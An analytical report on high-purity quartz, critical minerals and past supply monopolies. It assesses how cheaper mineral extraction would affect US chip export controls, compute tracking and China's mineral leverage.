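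China still buys Spruce Pine quartz for crucibles. Project Blue notes that Chinese manufacturers use it for the inner layer, which touches the melt. The American Ceramic Society says China has failed to make advanced chip-grade silicon at scale because it has no comparable deposit. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since Japan and South Korea have no such deposit either and make most of the world's wafers. The difficulty of learning to grow crystals seems a better explanation. According to the Society, growers learn by working under experts, and the skill takes a long time to perfect.

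### Synthetic silica and cultured quartz

Crucibles can be made from synthetic silica instead of natural quartz. Chemical companies make it by reacting a purified silicon compound with oxygen or water, and it can be purer than any mined quartz. Toolmakers already use it for lenses and for photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern.

The raw material for synthetic silica needn't be expensive. Silica is 47% silicon by weight, so even if a company started with finished polysilicon at $21 a kilogram, each kilogram of silica would need less than $10 worth of polysilicon. Starting with trichlorosilane, which polysilicon plants already make in large quantities, would be cheaper. Turning the silica into dense grains that fuse without bubbles is harder. Synthetic silica can also contain traces of water, which make it softer at high temperatures, so a crucible made entirely of it might sag.

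Crucible makers can avoid much of this problem by using synthetic silica only for the inner layer and natural quartz for the outside. Some crucibles for chip-grade silicon already have a synthetic lining. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine* found in 2024 that synthetic quartz was not available on the scale needed to replace Spruce Pine, but the chip industry needs little, which makes the shortage easier to fix. If the lining is a fifth of the crucible's weight, lining every chip crucible in the world would take about 1,600 tonnes of synthetic silica a year.

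China is also investing in synthetic quartz. OODA Loop's *The world is overly reliant on one US-located mine* reports a 100 million yuan (about $14 million) investment in Nantong Crystal, which makes it for semiconductor manufacturing.

Cultured quartz is another option. Companies make it by dissolving lower-grade quartz in a hot alkaline solution under high pressure and letting it crystallise on a seed. Manufacturers already grow nearly all the quartz in electronic timing devices this way. Goodin says it could replace natural high-purity quartz, but puts its price at about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most $12 for the natural material in 2025. The solution also contains sodium, which the producer would have to keep out of the crystal.

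A switch to cultured quartz would favour China, which supplied 89% of US imports of unmounted cultured quartz between 2021 and 2024. However, total US imports were only 70 tonnes in 2025, and producers would need many more pressure vessels to supply the crucible industry.

### What a more expensive crucible would add to a wafer

Even at $200 a kilogram, quartz would be a small part of what a chip costs. Suppose a 50 kg crucible produces one crystal, and the crystal yields 1,000 wafers of 300 mm, the standard size for advanced chips. The cost of the quartz is then:

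| Crucible material | Quartz per crucible | Quartz per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural quartz at $12 a kilogram | $600 | $0.60 |
| Natural quartz at $20 a kilogram, near the 2023 peak | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| 10 kg cultured lining, the rest natural at $12 | $2,480 | $2.48 |
| Cultured quartz throughout, at $200 a kilogram | $10,000 | $10.00 |

A crucible made entirely of cultured quartz would add $9.40 to the cost of each wafer. If a blank wafer sells for $100, that is about 9%, enough to matter to a company competing with other wafer makers. A chipmaker would hardly notice it, because one wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI processors. The extra cost would be roughly 16 cents per processor, or somewhat more per working processor.

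The silicon costs very little too. A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick and weighs about 128 grams. That much polysilicon costs $2.69 at the new US minimum price. The crystal grower must buy more, because some silicon stays in the crucible and more is lost in trimming, sawing and polishing. At 300 kg per 1,000 wafers, each wafer takes 300 grams, which costs $6.30.

Chip manufacturers don't publish their prices for finished wafers, but $20,000 is a reasonable round figure for an advanced one. The polysilicon is then about 0.03% of the wafer's price. Chip-grade polysilicon can cost more than the minimum, but even at three times the minimum it would be under 0.1% of the wafer's price. The silicon metal used to make it would cost less than a dollar.

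Almost all of a chip's value is added after the wafer is made, in lithography and the other steps of fabrication. A chipmaker short of crucible quartz would therefore pay nearly any price for it. High prices would draw quartz away from solar companies and make synthetic silica worth producing, but producing an approved crucible would still take time.

### Quartz as leverage

In *Silicon Security*, Daniel Bring proposes that the United States prepare to use Spruce Pine in its competition with China. The government doesn't know clearly where the high-purity quartz goes, because US trade statistics combine it with ordinary sand and other quartz. Bring wants separate trade codes for it and a place for it on the official list of critical minerals. These would be useful even if the government never restricted exports, since it needs the same information to judge the risks to US companies.

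The consultancy BRG is more sceptical. Its *When the Chips Are Down* argues that quartz is a real dependency but gives less leverage than China has with rare earths, which affect many more industries. It adds that the quartz passes through private companies, allied owners and foreign crucible makers, so no one government controls the supply. Washington could still require licences for exports from North Carolina, whoever owns the mines. Stopping the quartz from reaching China through other countries would be harder.

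A ban on quartz alone would also lose much of its effect because China could keep buying finished wafers from Japan and South Korea. Those wafers are made using crucibles that contain Spruce Pine quartz. To stop these purchases, the United States would have to persuade its allies to restrict wafer sales, and they would lose a large customer. The ban would first hurt Chinese solar manufacturers and wafer makers rather than AI chip designers.

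BRG and Chen et al. agree that qualification would slow any replacement. If China needed 28 months to build a plant, as Grandit expects, and customers took another year or two to approve the crucibles, replacement would take about four years, which would be a serious gap without stocks.

But quartz is easy to store, and it keeps indefinitely if it stays clean. If China's chip industry uses a quarter of the world's 8,000 tonnes a year, a four-year supply would be 8,000 tonnes. At $12 a kilogram, that would cost $96 million, less than 1% of the $12.7 billion in early Chinese chip subsidies that Khan examined. China may already have such a stockpile, and the US trade figures wouldn't show it.

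China could retaliate as well. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* reported that China was slowing shipments of germanium and quartz to Taiwan. A trade war over quartz could interrupt supplies of tool parts to the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's AI processors.

The case for using quartz as leverage is strongest in the short term, against a buyer with little stock. A cutoff might raise costs and disrupt Chinese wafer production for months, perhaps longer. The case for quartz as a lasting control on AI is much weaker, because the amounts involved are small, substitutes exist, and each threat would give China another reason to pay for those substitutes. An export ban could also lead Chinese companies to learn to do without Spruce Pine quartz just as the mines' owners are expanding capacity.

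### What automation could change

Driverless trucks would make almost no difference to this market. If digging and grinding a tonne of pegmatite costs $20, a quarter of the rock is quartz, and the plant recovers half of that quartz, then digging and grinding cost 16 cents per kilogram of quartz recovered. The best grades sell for up to $12 per kilogram. Cutting the digging and grinding cost by 90% would save about 14 cents per kilogram.

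Automation could help more with the search for pure deposits. A laboratory can measure the aluminium, titanium and lithium in quartz grains by vaporising tiny spots on them with a laser. Robots could test thousands of samples this way, and software could use the results to predict which kinds of rock are worth drilling. Companies could then rule out bad deposits before spending money on a plant. China has the most to gain, since it has many untested granites and pegmatites and a strong reason to find another Spruce Pine.

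Automated experiments could also improve purification by trying different acids, temperatures and gases on each type of quartz. This might make a 99.998% product good enough for crucibles, if the chemicals can reach the remaining impurities. For synthetic silica, the same approach could help companies find conditions that leave less water and fewer bubbles in the glass.

Qualification is slower because a crucible maker has to demonstrate the result at full size. If one crystal takes four days to grow and a customer wants to see 100, ten furnaces need 40 days. More furnaces would shorten that, and AI could spot a fault early and stop a bad run. But the chipmaker also has to process the wafers, which can take about three months, and then check that the chips work reliably. A chipmaker earning $20,000 from each finished wafer has little reason to risk a batch to save a few dollars on the crucible.

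That reluctance would weaken in a shortage, when the alternative was having no wafers. Automation might then cut the time needed to develop a replacement from four years to two or three, mainly by speeding up plant construction and the first rounds of testing. That would shorten the period in which the United States could use quartz against China, but it would also give American chipmakers a second source if Spruce Pine closed again.

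## How earlier supply monopolies ended or survived

If synthetic silica replaces Spruce Pine quartz in crucibles, chemists will have freed buyers from a dominant mineral supplier, as they have before. German chemists replaced Chilean nitrate during the First World War, and laboratories later learned to grow the quartz crystals that radio makers had bought from Brazil. In other disputes, buyers used less of the material, switched to a different one, or opened poorer or new deposits. Automated mining would mainly help open new deposits, which was the most important response in only one of five well-known episodes, the rise of American shale oil.

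| Supplier and share | Shock | Price | First response | Leverage faded after | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, about 56% of nitrogen (1913) | Blockade of Germany, 1914 | High in wartime, then fell | Synthetic nitrogen | 1–2 years for Germany, about 15 elsewhere | No |
| Brazil, nearly all radio-grade quartz | Wartime demand, 1940s | Wartime agencies controlled buying | More Brazilian quartz | About 30 years | Not for Brazil |
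| Zaire, 48% of cobalt (1975) | Rebel invasion, 1978 | Nearly five times higher | Panic buying, then substitution | About 4 years | Yes |
| China, over 90% of rare earths (2010) | Quota cut and halt in shipments | 10 to 45 times higher | Using less | 1–5 years | Yes |
| OPEC, about 40% of oil (2014) | Shale growth from 2008 | From over $100 a barrel to under $30 | New drilling | 6–8 years | Partly |

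In this table, leverage counts as faded once buyers could lose the supplier without a serious shortage, or once the supplier could no longer keep the price up. The dates are judgements.

### Chilean nitrate and synthetic ammonia

Chile's Atacama desert had the only large deposits of sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and arms makers turned into explosives. But farmers could also buy ammonium sulphate, a by-product of making coke and gas from coal. In 1913 Chile produced 2.77 million tons of nitrate containing 15–16% nitrogen, and the world made about 1.45 million tons of ammonium sulphate containing 20–21%. Chile's nitrate provided about 56% of the combined nitrogen in these two products and two minor synthetic fertilisers.

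Germany took 37.9% of Chile's nitrate in 1912 and none in 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The British navy's blockade of Germany had stopped the trade. Chile had not withheld nitrate and wanted to keep selling it to Germany.

Germany could replace the nitrate because the chemistry was ready. In 1909 Fritz Haber had built an apparatus that made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, using a catalyst at high temperature and pressure:

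**N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃**

Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process by September 1913. Wilhelm Ostwald's method then converted the ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. Bastias Saavedra's encyclopedia article repeats the view that Germany would otherwise have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915.

Haber's process had taken about four years to get from the laboratory to a factory. If he had started when the war began and taken as long, the factory would have opened in late 1918, around the time of the armistice.

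Chile did well until the First World War ended, because the United States bought the nitrate that Germany couldn't. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* treats the crisis of 1919–1922 as the turning point, when Chile lost the German market for good and synthetic nitrate became established. In 1930 Chile reorganised its producers into a trust, which Time's *Business & Finance* linked to synthetic competition. An international nitrogen cartel formed the same year, according to Strotmann (2021). Neither restored Chile's old position. The industry went bankrupt in the early 1930s. By the Second World War it had recovered and was selling fertiliser to the United States under yearly contracts (*Fertilizer for Victory*), but its customers now had alternatives.

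### Brazilian quartz for radios

A thin wafer of quartz vibrates at a very steady rate, so it can keep a radio on its frequency. Quartz is one of the most common minerals, but radio makers needed large, flawless crystals, and nearly all of those came from Brazil.

Import figures suggest that demand did more than submarines to cause the wartime quartz shortage in the United States. According to *Geology of Quartz Crystal Deposits*, the country imported 67,052 pounds of Brazilian quartz in 1939, 126,521 pounds in 1940, and hundreds of tons after that, so imports must have at least tripled after 1940 despite the submarines. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* instead attributes the shortage to submarines that cut off the Brazilian supply. Mines in Arkansas, Virginia, North Carolina and California produced too little to make a noticeable difference.

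Learning to mass-produce quartz crystals took much longer than the war lasted. Experimenters had been trying to grow them for about a century, but apart from Giorgio Spezia's work around 1900, they had produced only tiny ones. British and German researchers started again in the early 1940s, and Americans followed. *High Quality Synthetic Quartz Crystal Growth for the Information Technology* dates mass production to the 1970s, about 30 years after the shortage.

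Growers still need natural quartz to dissolve, but they can use small fragments that radio makers would not have bought. Brazil's rare crystals had been valuable because they were large and flawless, and the new process made such crystals from ordinary quartz. The trade has since become concentrated in China, which now supplies most US imports of cultured quartz.

### The cobalt shock of 1978

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mined 47.6% of the world's cobalt in 1975. In May 1978 about 5,000 rebels invaded Shaba, the mining province, and cut the main power line. One large mine flooded and took two months to return to full capacity. The cobalt price rose from $5.20 a pound in 1977 to $25 in February 1979, and dealers charged as much as $45.

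Yet Alonso, Field and colleagues point out in *Material Availability and the Supply Chain* that Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in an average year from 1975 to 1977. Demand was already growing, and frightened customers bought extra. The US government had made matters worse by ending sales from its stockpile in 1976, when it held 41 million pounds, more than two years of national consumption. It then set a target of 85.4 million pounds, which made it a future buyer in the market it had been supplying.

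Magnet makers changed materials quickly. Most had used alnico, an alloy that contains aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Where size and weight mattered, they moved to magnets made of cobalt and a rare earth, usually samarium. These magnets were so strong that a product needed less cobalt. Loudspeaker makers with room for a larger magnet could use ferrite, which is mostly iron oxide.

The change in US consumption varied widely by use:

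| Use | 1975–1977 average (million pounds) | 1979–1981 average (million pounds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, including magnets | 4.4 | 2.8 | −36% |
| Ceramics | 1.8 | 0.6 | −67% |
| Paints | 2.7 | 2.1 | −22% |
| Transport, mainly jet engines | 3.5 | 5.8 | +66% |
| All uses | 17.4 | 16.1 | −7% |

Engine makers had few substitutes for cobalt, and aircraft production was rising. Consumption outside transport fell by 26%, while total consumption fell by 7%. The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market* describes a large drop in demand, which fits the 26% figure better. Recycling also doubled. American companies considered reopening a mine in Idaho and collecting nodules from the seabed, but prices fell in the early 1980s and made domestic mining unprofitable.

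High cobalt prices also encouraged researchers to find a magnet without cobalt, according to InTeGrate's *Unit 2 Reading*. Japanese and American companies developed the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s. Adopting it made magnet makers less dependent on Zaire, but China later came to dominate the supply of neodymium.

Congo's (formerly Zaire's) share of cobalt mining had fallen to 30.5% by 2004. The country now produces about 70% of the world's cobalt, according to *Samarium Cobalt Pricing Is Shifting* by the magnet seller Apex Magnets. In 2025 Congo suspended exports and then replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled.

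### Rare earths in 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and Japan detained its captain. Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China stopped on 21 September. Japan released the captain on 25 September, but shipment delays continued until mid-November.

Wang, Cook and Teixeira make a convincing case in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that China did impose an embargo, though it never announced one. In a Japanese government survey, all 31 companies that said they traded rare earths reported obstacles. Some researchers have concluded from trade statistics that there was no embargo, but those statistics combine cheap and expensive rare earths, and monthly figures could easily miss a halt that began late in September.

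China had also cut its export quotas in July, before the collision, partly to favour its own manufacturers. Prices outside China rose by factors of 10 to 45, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Petroleum News reported that the price of europium oxide, a red phosphor for screens and lamps, rose from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to $3,800 in 2011 and later fell to about $225.

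Eugene Gholz, a political scientist, is the best-known proponent of the view that markets blunted China's pressure. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 Council on Foreign Relations report, he described how Chinese exporters got around the quotas. Some smuggled rare earths, and others mixed in a little of another metal and sold the result as an alloy that the quotas didn't cover. Oil refiners also managed with less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers used less dysprosium.

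Gholz and Hughes (2021) chose China's embargo on Japan for *Market structure and economic sanctions* because it should have been a best case for sanctions. China supplied nearly the whole market, and Japan was a large customer. If companies could keep the cost low even then, estimates that ignore how companies adjust will exaggerate the effect of sanctions.

Alfaro and colleagues studied many more industries. They found that patents for using rare earths more efficiently or avoiding them surged outside China after 2010. They also compared export growth before and after the restrictions. For each standard deviation of greater sensitivity to rare-earth supply, an industry's exports grew an extra 0.35 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2018, or nearly 3% over the eight years. The restrictions may even have helped the foreign industries they threatened.

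This depends on having time to invent. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, countries outside China suffer considerable losses if technology is held fixed, but almost all of the loss disappears if technology can adapt. Their estimates also imply that research on rare earths drew scarce effort away from other inventions.

Gholz's argument is strongest for a restriction that lasts for years. Japan released the captain four days after shipments stopped, before any company could have redesigned a magnet. The halt may not have secured the release, because China had also detained four Japanese citizens and suspended official exchanges. But a government that wants one quick concession may not care whether its customers find alternatives five years later.

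### Molycorp's bankruptcy

High prices revived Mountain Pass, the Californian mine that had once led the world in rare earths. Its owner, Molycorp, reached a market value of $6 billion, according to High Country News' *Why rare earth mining in the West is a bust*. By 15 June 2015, Molycorp's value had fallen to $101 million and it owed $1.7 billion. It filed for bankruptcy protection that month, then closed the mine.

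Molycorp had struggled to get its new plant running properly. It had also paid $1.2 billion for a Canadian processing company in 2012, after prices had peaked, according to Mining Weekly's *Cautionary rare earths tale found in Molycorp's rise and fall*. Its customers' success in using less rare earth material hurt it too. Mountain Pass produces mostly cerium and lanthanum, which were among the easiest rare earths to use less of. *'Sick industry' struggles to take on China* (Quiñones, 2015) puts the price of a one-ton bag of lanthanum oxide at about $100,000 in 2011. The same bag would have cost about $1,000 in 2025.

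When Molycorp idled Mountain Pass, it planned to keep serving customers from its plants in Estonia and China, according to *Molycorp shuts down Mountain Pass rare earth plant*. Lynas, the Australian producer, survived the same fall in prices. It had richer ore and a loan from Japan's state minerals agency and a trading company that wanted the supply to continue. Wang and colleagues draw the same lesson from 2010, that governments have to keep alternative producers in business rather than just help them start.

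### Why China's position survived

The new mines reduced China's share of rare earth mining, which Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls* says fell from over 90% to about 70% by 2014. That share has barely changed since, and China's share of refining is even higher. Japan tried hardest to diversify, but RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* finds that the country still buys more than half of its rare earths from China.

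*Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026) attributes this to long-term government support. It cites an estimate of $9–10 billion in support for rare earths between 2010 and 2019. China also banned exports of some refining and magnet-making technology as early as 2008. Demand from Chinese manufacturers was growing, so China's refineries could expand even when foreign customers bought less.

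China has also closed off some of the workarounds Gholz described. It merged its producers into four large companies by 2021, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China, Rare Earths and 'Weaponized Interdependence'*, and into two by January 2025, according to Teer. Two state-owned companies are easier to monitor than dozens of competing ones. Current licences also track who uses the material, whereas the 2010 quotas mainly limited quantity. China relaxed those quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but the United States is poorly placed to bring another case while it restricts chip exports on security grounds.

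War on the Rocks argues that such leverage is strongest at the start, because high prices bring in governments and investors. China can slow that response by allowing some exports, as it apparently did with Japan in 2026. Teer finds that China had already increased most exports again in late 2025, though to lower levels than before.

*Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, by the advocacy group C3 Solutions, argues that the danger is overstated. It argues that China's industry grew mainly because of low costs and domestic priorities, and that the evidence for deliberate flooding of markets is weak. Molycorp's bankruptcy doesn't settle whether the flooding was deliberate, since prices would have fallen after the panic anyway. But a foreign refinery that can't compete will close whatever China's motives are, leaving buyers just as dependent on Chinese supply.

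Gholz seems right about the damage in 2010, but his argument was less accurate about how long China's leverage would last, because companies adapted to the shortage and then returned to the cheapest supplier.

### Shale oil and OPEC

Shale oil is the best precedent for how cheaper extraction can weaken a dominant supplier. Americans had long known that some deep layers of rock held enormous amounts of oil, but the oil could hardly flow through them.

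Drillers solved this by combining two older techniques. They drill down two or three kilometres, turn the well sideways and follow the layer for a similar distance. They pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. The Texas company Mitchell Energy began experimenting on shale gas in 1981 and found a cheap method in the late 1990s. Companies applied it to oil on a large scale from about 2008. Even this success came more than 25 years after the first experiments, although output then grew very quickly.

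US crude oil production grew from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 8.8 million in 2014 and 12.3 million in 2019, and the growth came from rock that had been nearly worthless a few years earlier.

In 1973, Arab members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that Saudi Arabia leads, cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Over the next twelve years, drivers bought smaller cars, utilities switched from oil to coal and nuclear energy, and companies opened fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half to under 30%. Saudi Arabia cut its output by about two-thirds to support the price, then gave up, and in 1986 the price halved. OPEC had regained its power by the 2000s, as demand in Asia grew.

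In November 2014, as US shale output grew, OPEC declined to cut its own production to make room for it. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel earlier that year to under $30 by January 2016. More than a hundred North American producers went bankrupt, but US output fell by only about a tenth before recovering. The surviving companies drilled longer wells in better places. A typical new well might have needed $70 a barrel or more to break even in 2014, and by 2019 it needed around $50. At the end of 2016 OPEC resumed cutting output, this time with Russia's help.

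Shale lowered the oil price less than this history suggests. Lutz Kilian (2017), in *The Impact of the Fracking Boom on Arab Oil Producers*, estimated that oil would have cost about $10 a barrel more in mid-2014 without shale. He found no evidence that shale was a major cause of the $64 fall over the following months, so weaker demand and other supply must explain much of the drop.

Shale also did more to protect the United States from an embargo than from high prices. Net imports supplied 60% of the oil the country used in 2005, and it became a net exporter in 2020. But the price American drivers pay still depends on the world market. OPEC and its partners withdrew nearly a tenth of world supply in 2020 and announced another large cut in 2022 over American objections.

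### Where the comparison with minor metals fails

A shale company needed only a new way to get oil out of the ground, because existing American pipelines and refineries could take most of the oil. A rare-earth mine outside China also needs a separation plant and a magnet factory. Camba (2025) similarly rejects comparisons with the 1973 oil crisis because China's power over rare earths comes more from industrial processing than from ore.

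OPEC also sheltered its competitors by limiting output, which kept the price of oil far above Saudi Arabia's production costs and let shale companies make money. China has usually kept its own output of gallium and rare earths high and their prices low. Since 2023, its export restrictions have raised prices in Europe and created a similar opening for competitors, but China can close it by granting more licences.

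Flooding the gallium market would cost China little. If Saudi Arabia exports 7 million barrels of oil a day, a price fall of $50 a barrel costs it about $128 billion a year, and oil pays for most of its government. If China halved a gallium price of $300 a kilogram, producers would lose about $135 million on the world's annual output of 900 tonnes, and Chinese chipmakers would get part of that back through cheaper gallium.

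Market size also matters to investors. At $100 a barrel, 90 million barrels of oil a day are worth $3.3 trillion a year. Thousands of companies could experiment with shale, and only one had to find a better method for the others to copy it. The world's yearly output of gallium is worth about $520 million at the 2025 US import price, which leaves room for only a few plants.

A shale well costs several million dollars and can start producing within months. Its output is highest at the start and falls by more than half in the first year, so investors get much of their money back early. They can stop drilling when the price falls and start again when it rises. A refinery, by contrast, has to earn back its cost over perhaps twenty years. Oil producers can also sell future output at a fixed price on an exchange, while gallium and rare earths trade in small private deals, as Teer notes.

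Some of these differences could shrink. If robots made small refineries quick and cheap to build, investors would risk less money and recover it sooner. A government purchase guarantee can also serve the same purpose as an oil futures market. Cheaper mining alone would remove none of the other obstacles.

### Which responses did most

No response worked best in every episode:

| Episode | Using less | Changing material | Making it synthetically | Poorer or new deposits |
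|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate in Germany | Some, as farmers went short | Little | **Most** | None |
| Radio quartz | Some | Little | **Most**, but decades later | Little |
| Cobalt | Some, including recycling | **Most** | Not possible | Little at first |
| Rare earths after 2010 | **Most** | Some | Not possible | Some, from about 2012 |
| Oil, 1973–1986 | Much | Much | Little | Much |
| Oil after 2008 | Some | Little | Little | **Most** |

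Using less of a material and switching to another are sometimes hard to separate. Samarium magnets, for example, replaced one cobalt alloy with another and also saved cobalt. The quartz row also omits buying more from Brazil, which helped most during the war itself.

Companies usually start by using less of a scarce mineral because they can do so in their existing factories. A refinery can order a different catalyst for its next delivery, while a new mine takes years to open. Manufacturers switched materials quickly in loudspeakers and paint but slowly in jet engines, which have to pass safety tests.

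Chemists can make a compound from its elements, but no practical process makes one element from another. Germany could make nitrate using nitrogen from the air, and quartz growers could dissolve cheaper quartz to grow crystals. Gallium, germanium and dysprosium are elements, so they can't practically be synthesized. High-purity quartz for crucibles is the only material in this group that a synthetic version could replace, as happened with nitrate. For the others, the realistic choices are using less, switching to other materials and recovering more from rock or waste.

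Cheap extraction might have mattered more in some of these cases if it had come earlier. An automated mine in Idaho in 1979 might have survived the fall in cobalt prices. Mountain Pass is a weaker example, because Molycorp's problems were mostly with its processing plant and debts.

### What five cases can support

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened. Alonso and colleagues say they chose cobalt because it illustrates so many kinds of response. Supply monopolies that nobody challenged would look very different. For decades, for example, Brazil has produced around 90% of the world's niobium, a metal used to strengthen steel. Its main producer has kept supplies reliable and prices fairly steady, so steelmakers have had little reason to look elsewhere.

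Even a random sample of five would be too small to estimate how often supply monopolies lose their leverage. If half of all such monopolies lost it within ten years, a random sample of five would still include four or five of those cases by chance about 19% of the time.

The episodes also differ in why supply fell short. A blockade stopped Chilean nitrate from reaching Germany, rebels disrupted Zaire's cobalt mines, and demand for quartz exceeded what Brazil could supply. Only China in 2010 and the Arab oil producers in 1973 withheld a material to get a political concession. A supplier that does this can also adjust the restriction as its customers adapt. The nitrate, quartz and cobalt cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly industry can replace a material than of how long a government can keep its leverage.

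War also distorts the timing of these examples. Germany would have paid almost any price for nitrogen in 1915, and American radio makers had government support. A company choosing a gallium supplier in peacetime compares prices, so it might take ten years to make a change that a country at war would make in two, or it might never make it.

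## What cheap extraction would do to each kind of compute control

If buyers found cheap gallium and dysprosium outside China, whether in two years or ten, most compute controls would work much as before, because they depend on scarce factories and machines rather than scarce ores. China's own mineral controls would weaken the most. The larger effect on AI might be political, since the United States could tighten its chip controls with less fear of losing access to Chinese minerals.

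| Control | Scarce step | Is it a mineral? | Direct loss if extraction gets cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and allied chip controls | Advanced fabrication and fast memory | No | Almost none |
| Limits on chipmaking tools | Lithography machines and their optics | No | Almost none |
| Tracking of chips and data centres | A few factories where officials can count chips | No | Slight |
| China's mineral controls | Recovery, separation and magnet making | Partly | Large for gallium, smaller for rare earths |
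| Withholding or monitoring chip materials | Crucible quartz and chip-grade silicon | Yes | Large, but the control is weak anyway |

### Advanced chips and the tools that make them

China already has the world's cheapest gallium and rare earths and makes most of the world's polysilicon, yet it makes few advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

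McGuire reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million processors in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both use the companies' published plans.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US restrictions on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

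Huawei's processors are also weaker because SMIC, which makes them, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and has to expose the same layer several times with older ones. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The number of wafers is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year.

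Cheaper mining would not relieve any of these shortages. It would give ASML and TSMC a safer supply of magnets and gases, but both companies need only small amounts, which they could stockpile.

### Tracking chips and data centres

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to track compute, including an international registry of AI chips and reports from cloud companies on large training runs. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

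Such tracking would mainly address smuggling. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, cites an estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced processors into China in 2024. The middle estimate was 140,000, and the smuggled chips made up 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity.

Cheap extraction could make data centres slightly easier to hide. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China might put large clusters at aluminium smelters or other sites that already use a lot of electricity. A big smelter draws several hundred megawatts, more than enough to mask a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Low-grade ore takes more energy to process, so a country that relied on it would have more such sites. Inspectors could still count the chips at the factories that make them.

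### Limiting chip output through its materials

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. A government that took the comparison further might try to limit chip production by monitoring or withholding a raw material, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. This would be difficult because AI chips need so little of any material.

If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million processors contains two of the largest dies, a wafer holds 60 of them, and half are defective, Nvidia needs about 390,000 wafers. Growing the silicon for them takes around 120 tonnes of polysilicon and 390 crucibles, which contain 20 tonnes of high-purity quartz. That is about a quarter of 1% of the polysilicon and quartz that the chip industry uses in a year. Memory would add to the total, but inspectors would still be looking for a very small fraction of the industry's supply.

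Withholding the quartz would be no easier. Epoch AI cites a forecast that China's largest memory maker, CXMT, will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. Crucibles for a year's production at that rate would need about 18 tonnes of quartz, which costs roughly $216,000 at $12 a kilogram, so a ten-year stock would cost about $2.2 million.

Better purification would eventually remove even this small amount of leverage. A government that wants to limit AI chips would do better to monitor finished processors or HBM, because few companies make them and officials can count them one by one.

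### China's mineral controls

Cheap low-grade sources would weaken the gallium controls most, because an alumina refinery outside China needs little more than a recovery plant to produce gallium. They would do less to the rare-earth controls, because countries outside China have lost expertise in making alloys, processing powders and sintering magnets (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*).

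Foreign buyers also get many of their Chinese minerals inside other products. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that more critical minerals generally arrive in manufactured goods than as direct imports. A new dysprosium mine in Brazil doesn't help a carmaker that buys finished Chinese motors until someone outside China also makes the magnets and motors.

Cheap extraction could even help China. Sanderson calls China's dependence on Myanmar for heavy rare earths a strategic vulnerability. If Chinese companies could profitably extract them from poorer clays or waste at home, an interruption in supply from Myanmar would no longer threaten China's magnet factories.

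### The case that chip controls would get stronger

The United States has held back some chip controls. *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that fear of retaliation may repeatedly constrain US policy. The clearest example is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in the 2025 truce. The argument is that if minerals are China's best means of retaliation and cheap extraction removes that leverage, Washington can tighten the rules and keep them tight.

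Cheap extraction might benefit allies more than the United States. The chip controls work only if the Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of their chipmaking tools, and the Carnegie Endowment reads China's December 2024 ban partly as a warning to such countries. China has since put direct pressure on Japan. In February 2026, according to Rhodium Group, it prohibited dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies. Japan would find it easier to keep restricting those tools if it had its own dysprosium supply.

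Camba thinks the United States would win a contest of this kind even without cheap extraction. He compares US chip controls with China's mineral controls on how long they last, how hard the product is to replace, how precisely a government can target them, whether using them strengthens or weakens them, and what they cost to maintain. He rates chip controls higher on all five. Chip designs keep improving, so a country that catches up with one generation is already behind the next, whereas neodymium from a new refinery is as good as neodymium from China.

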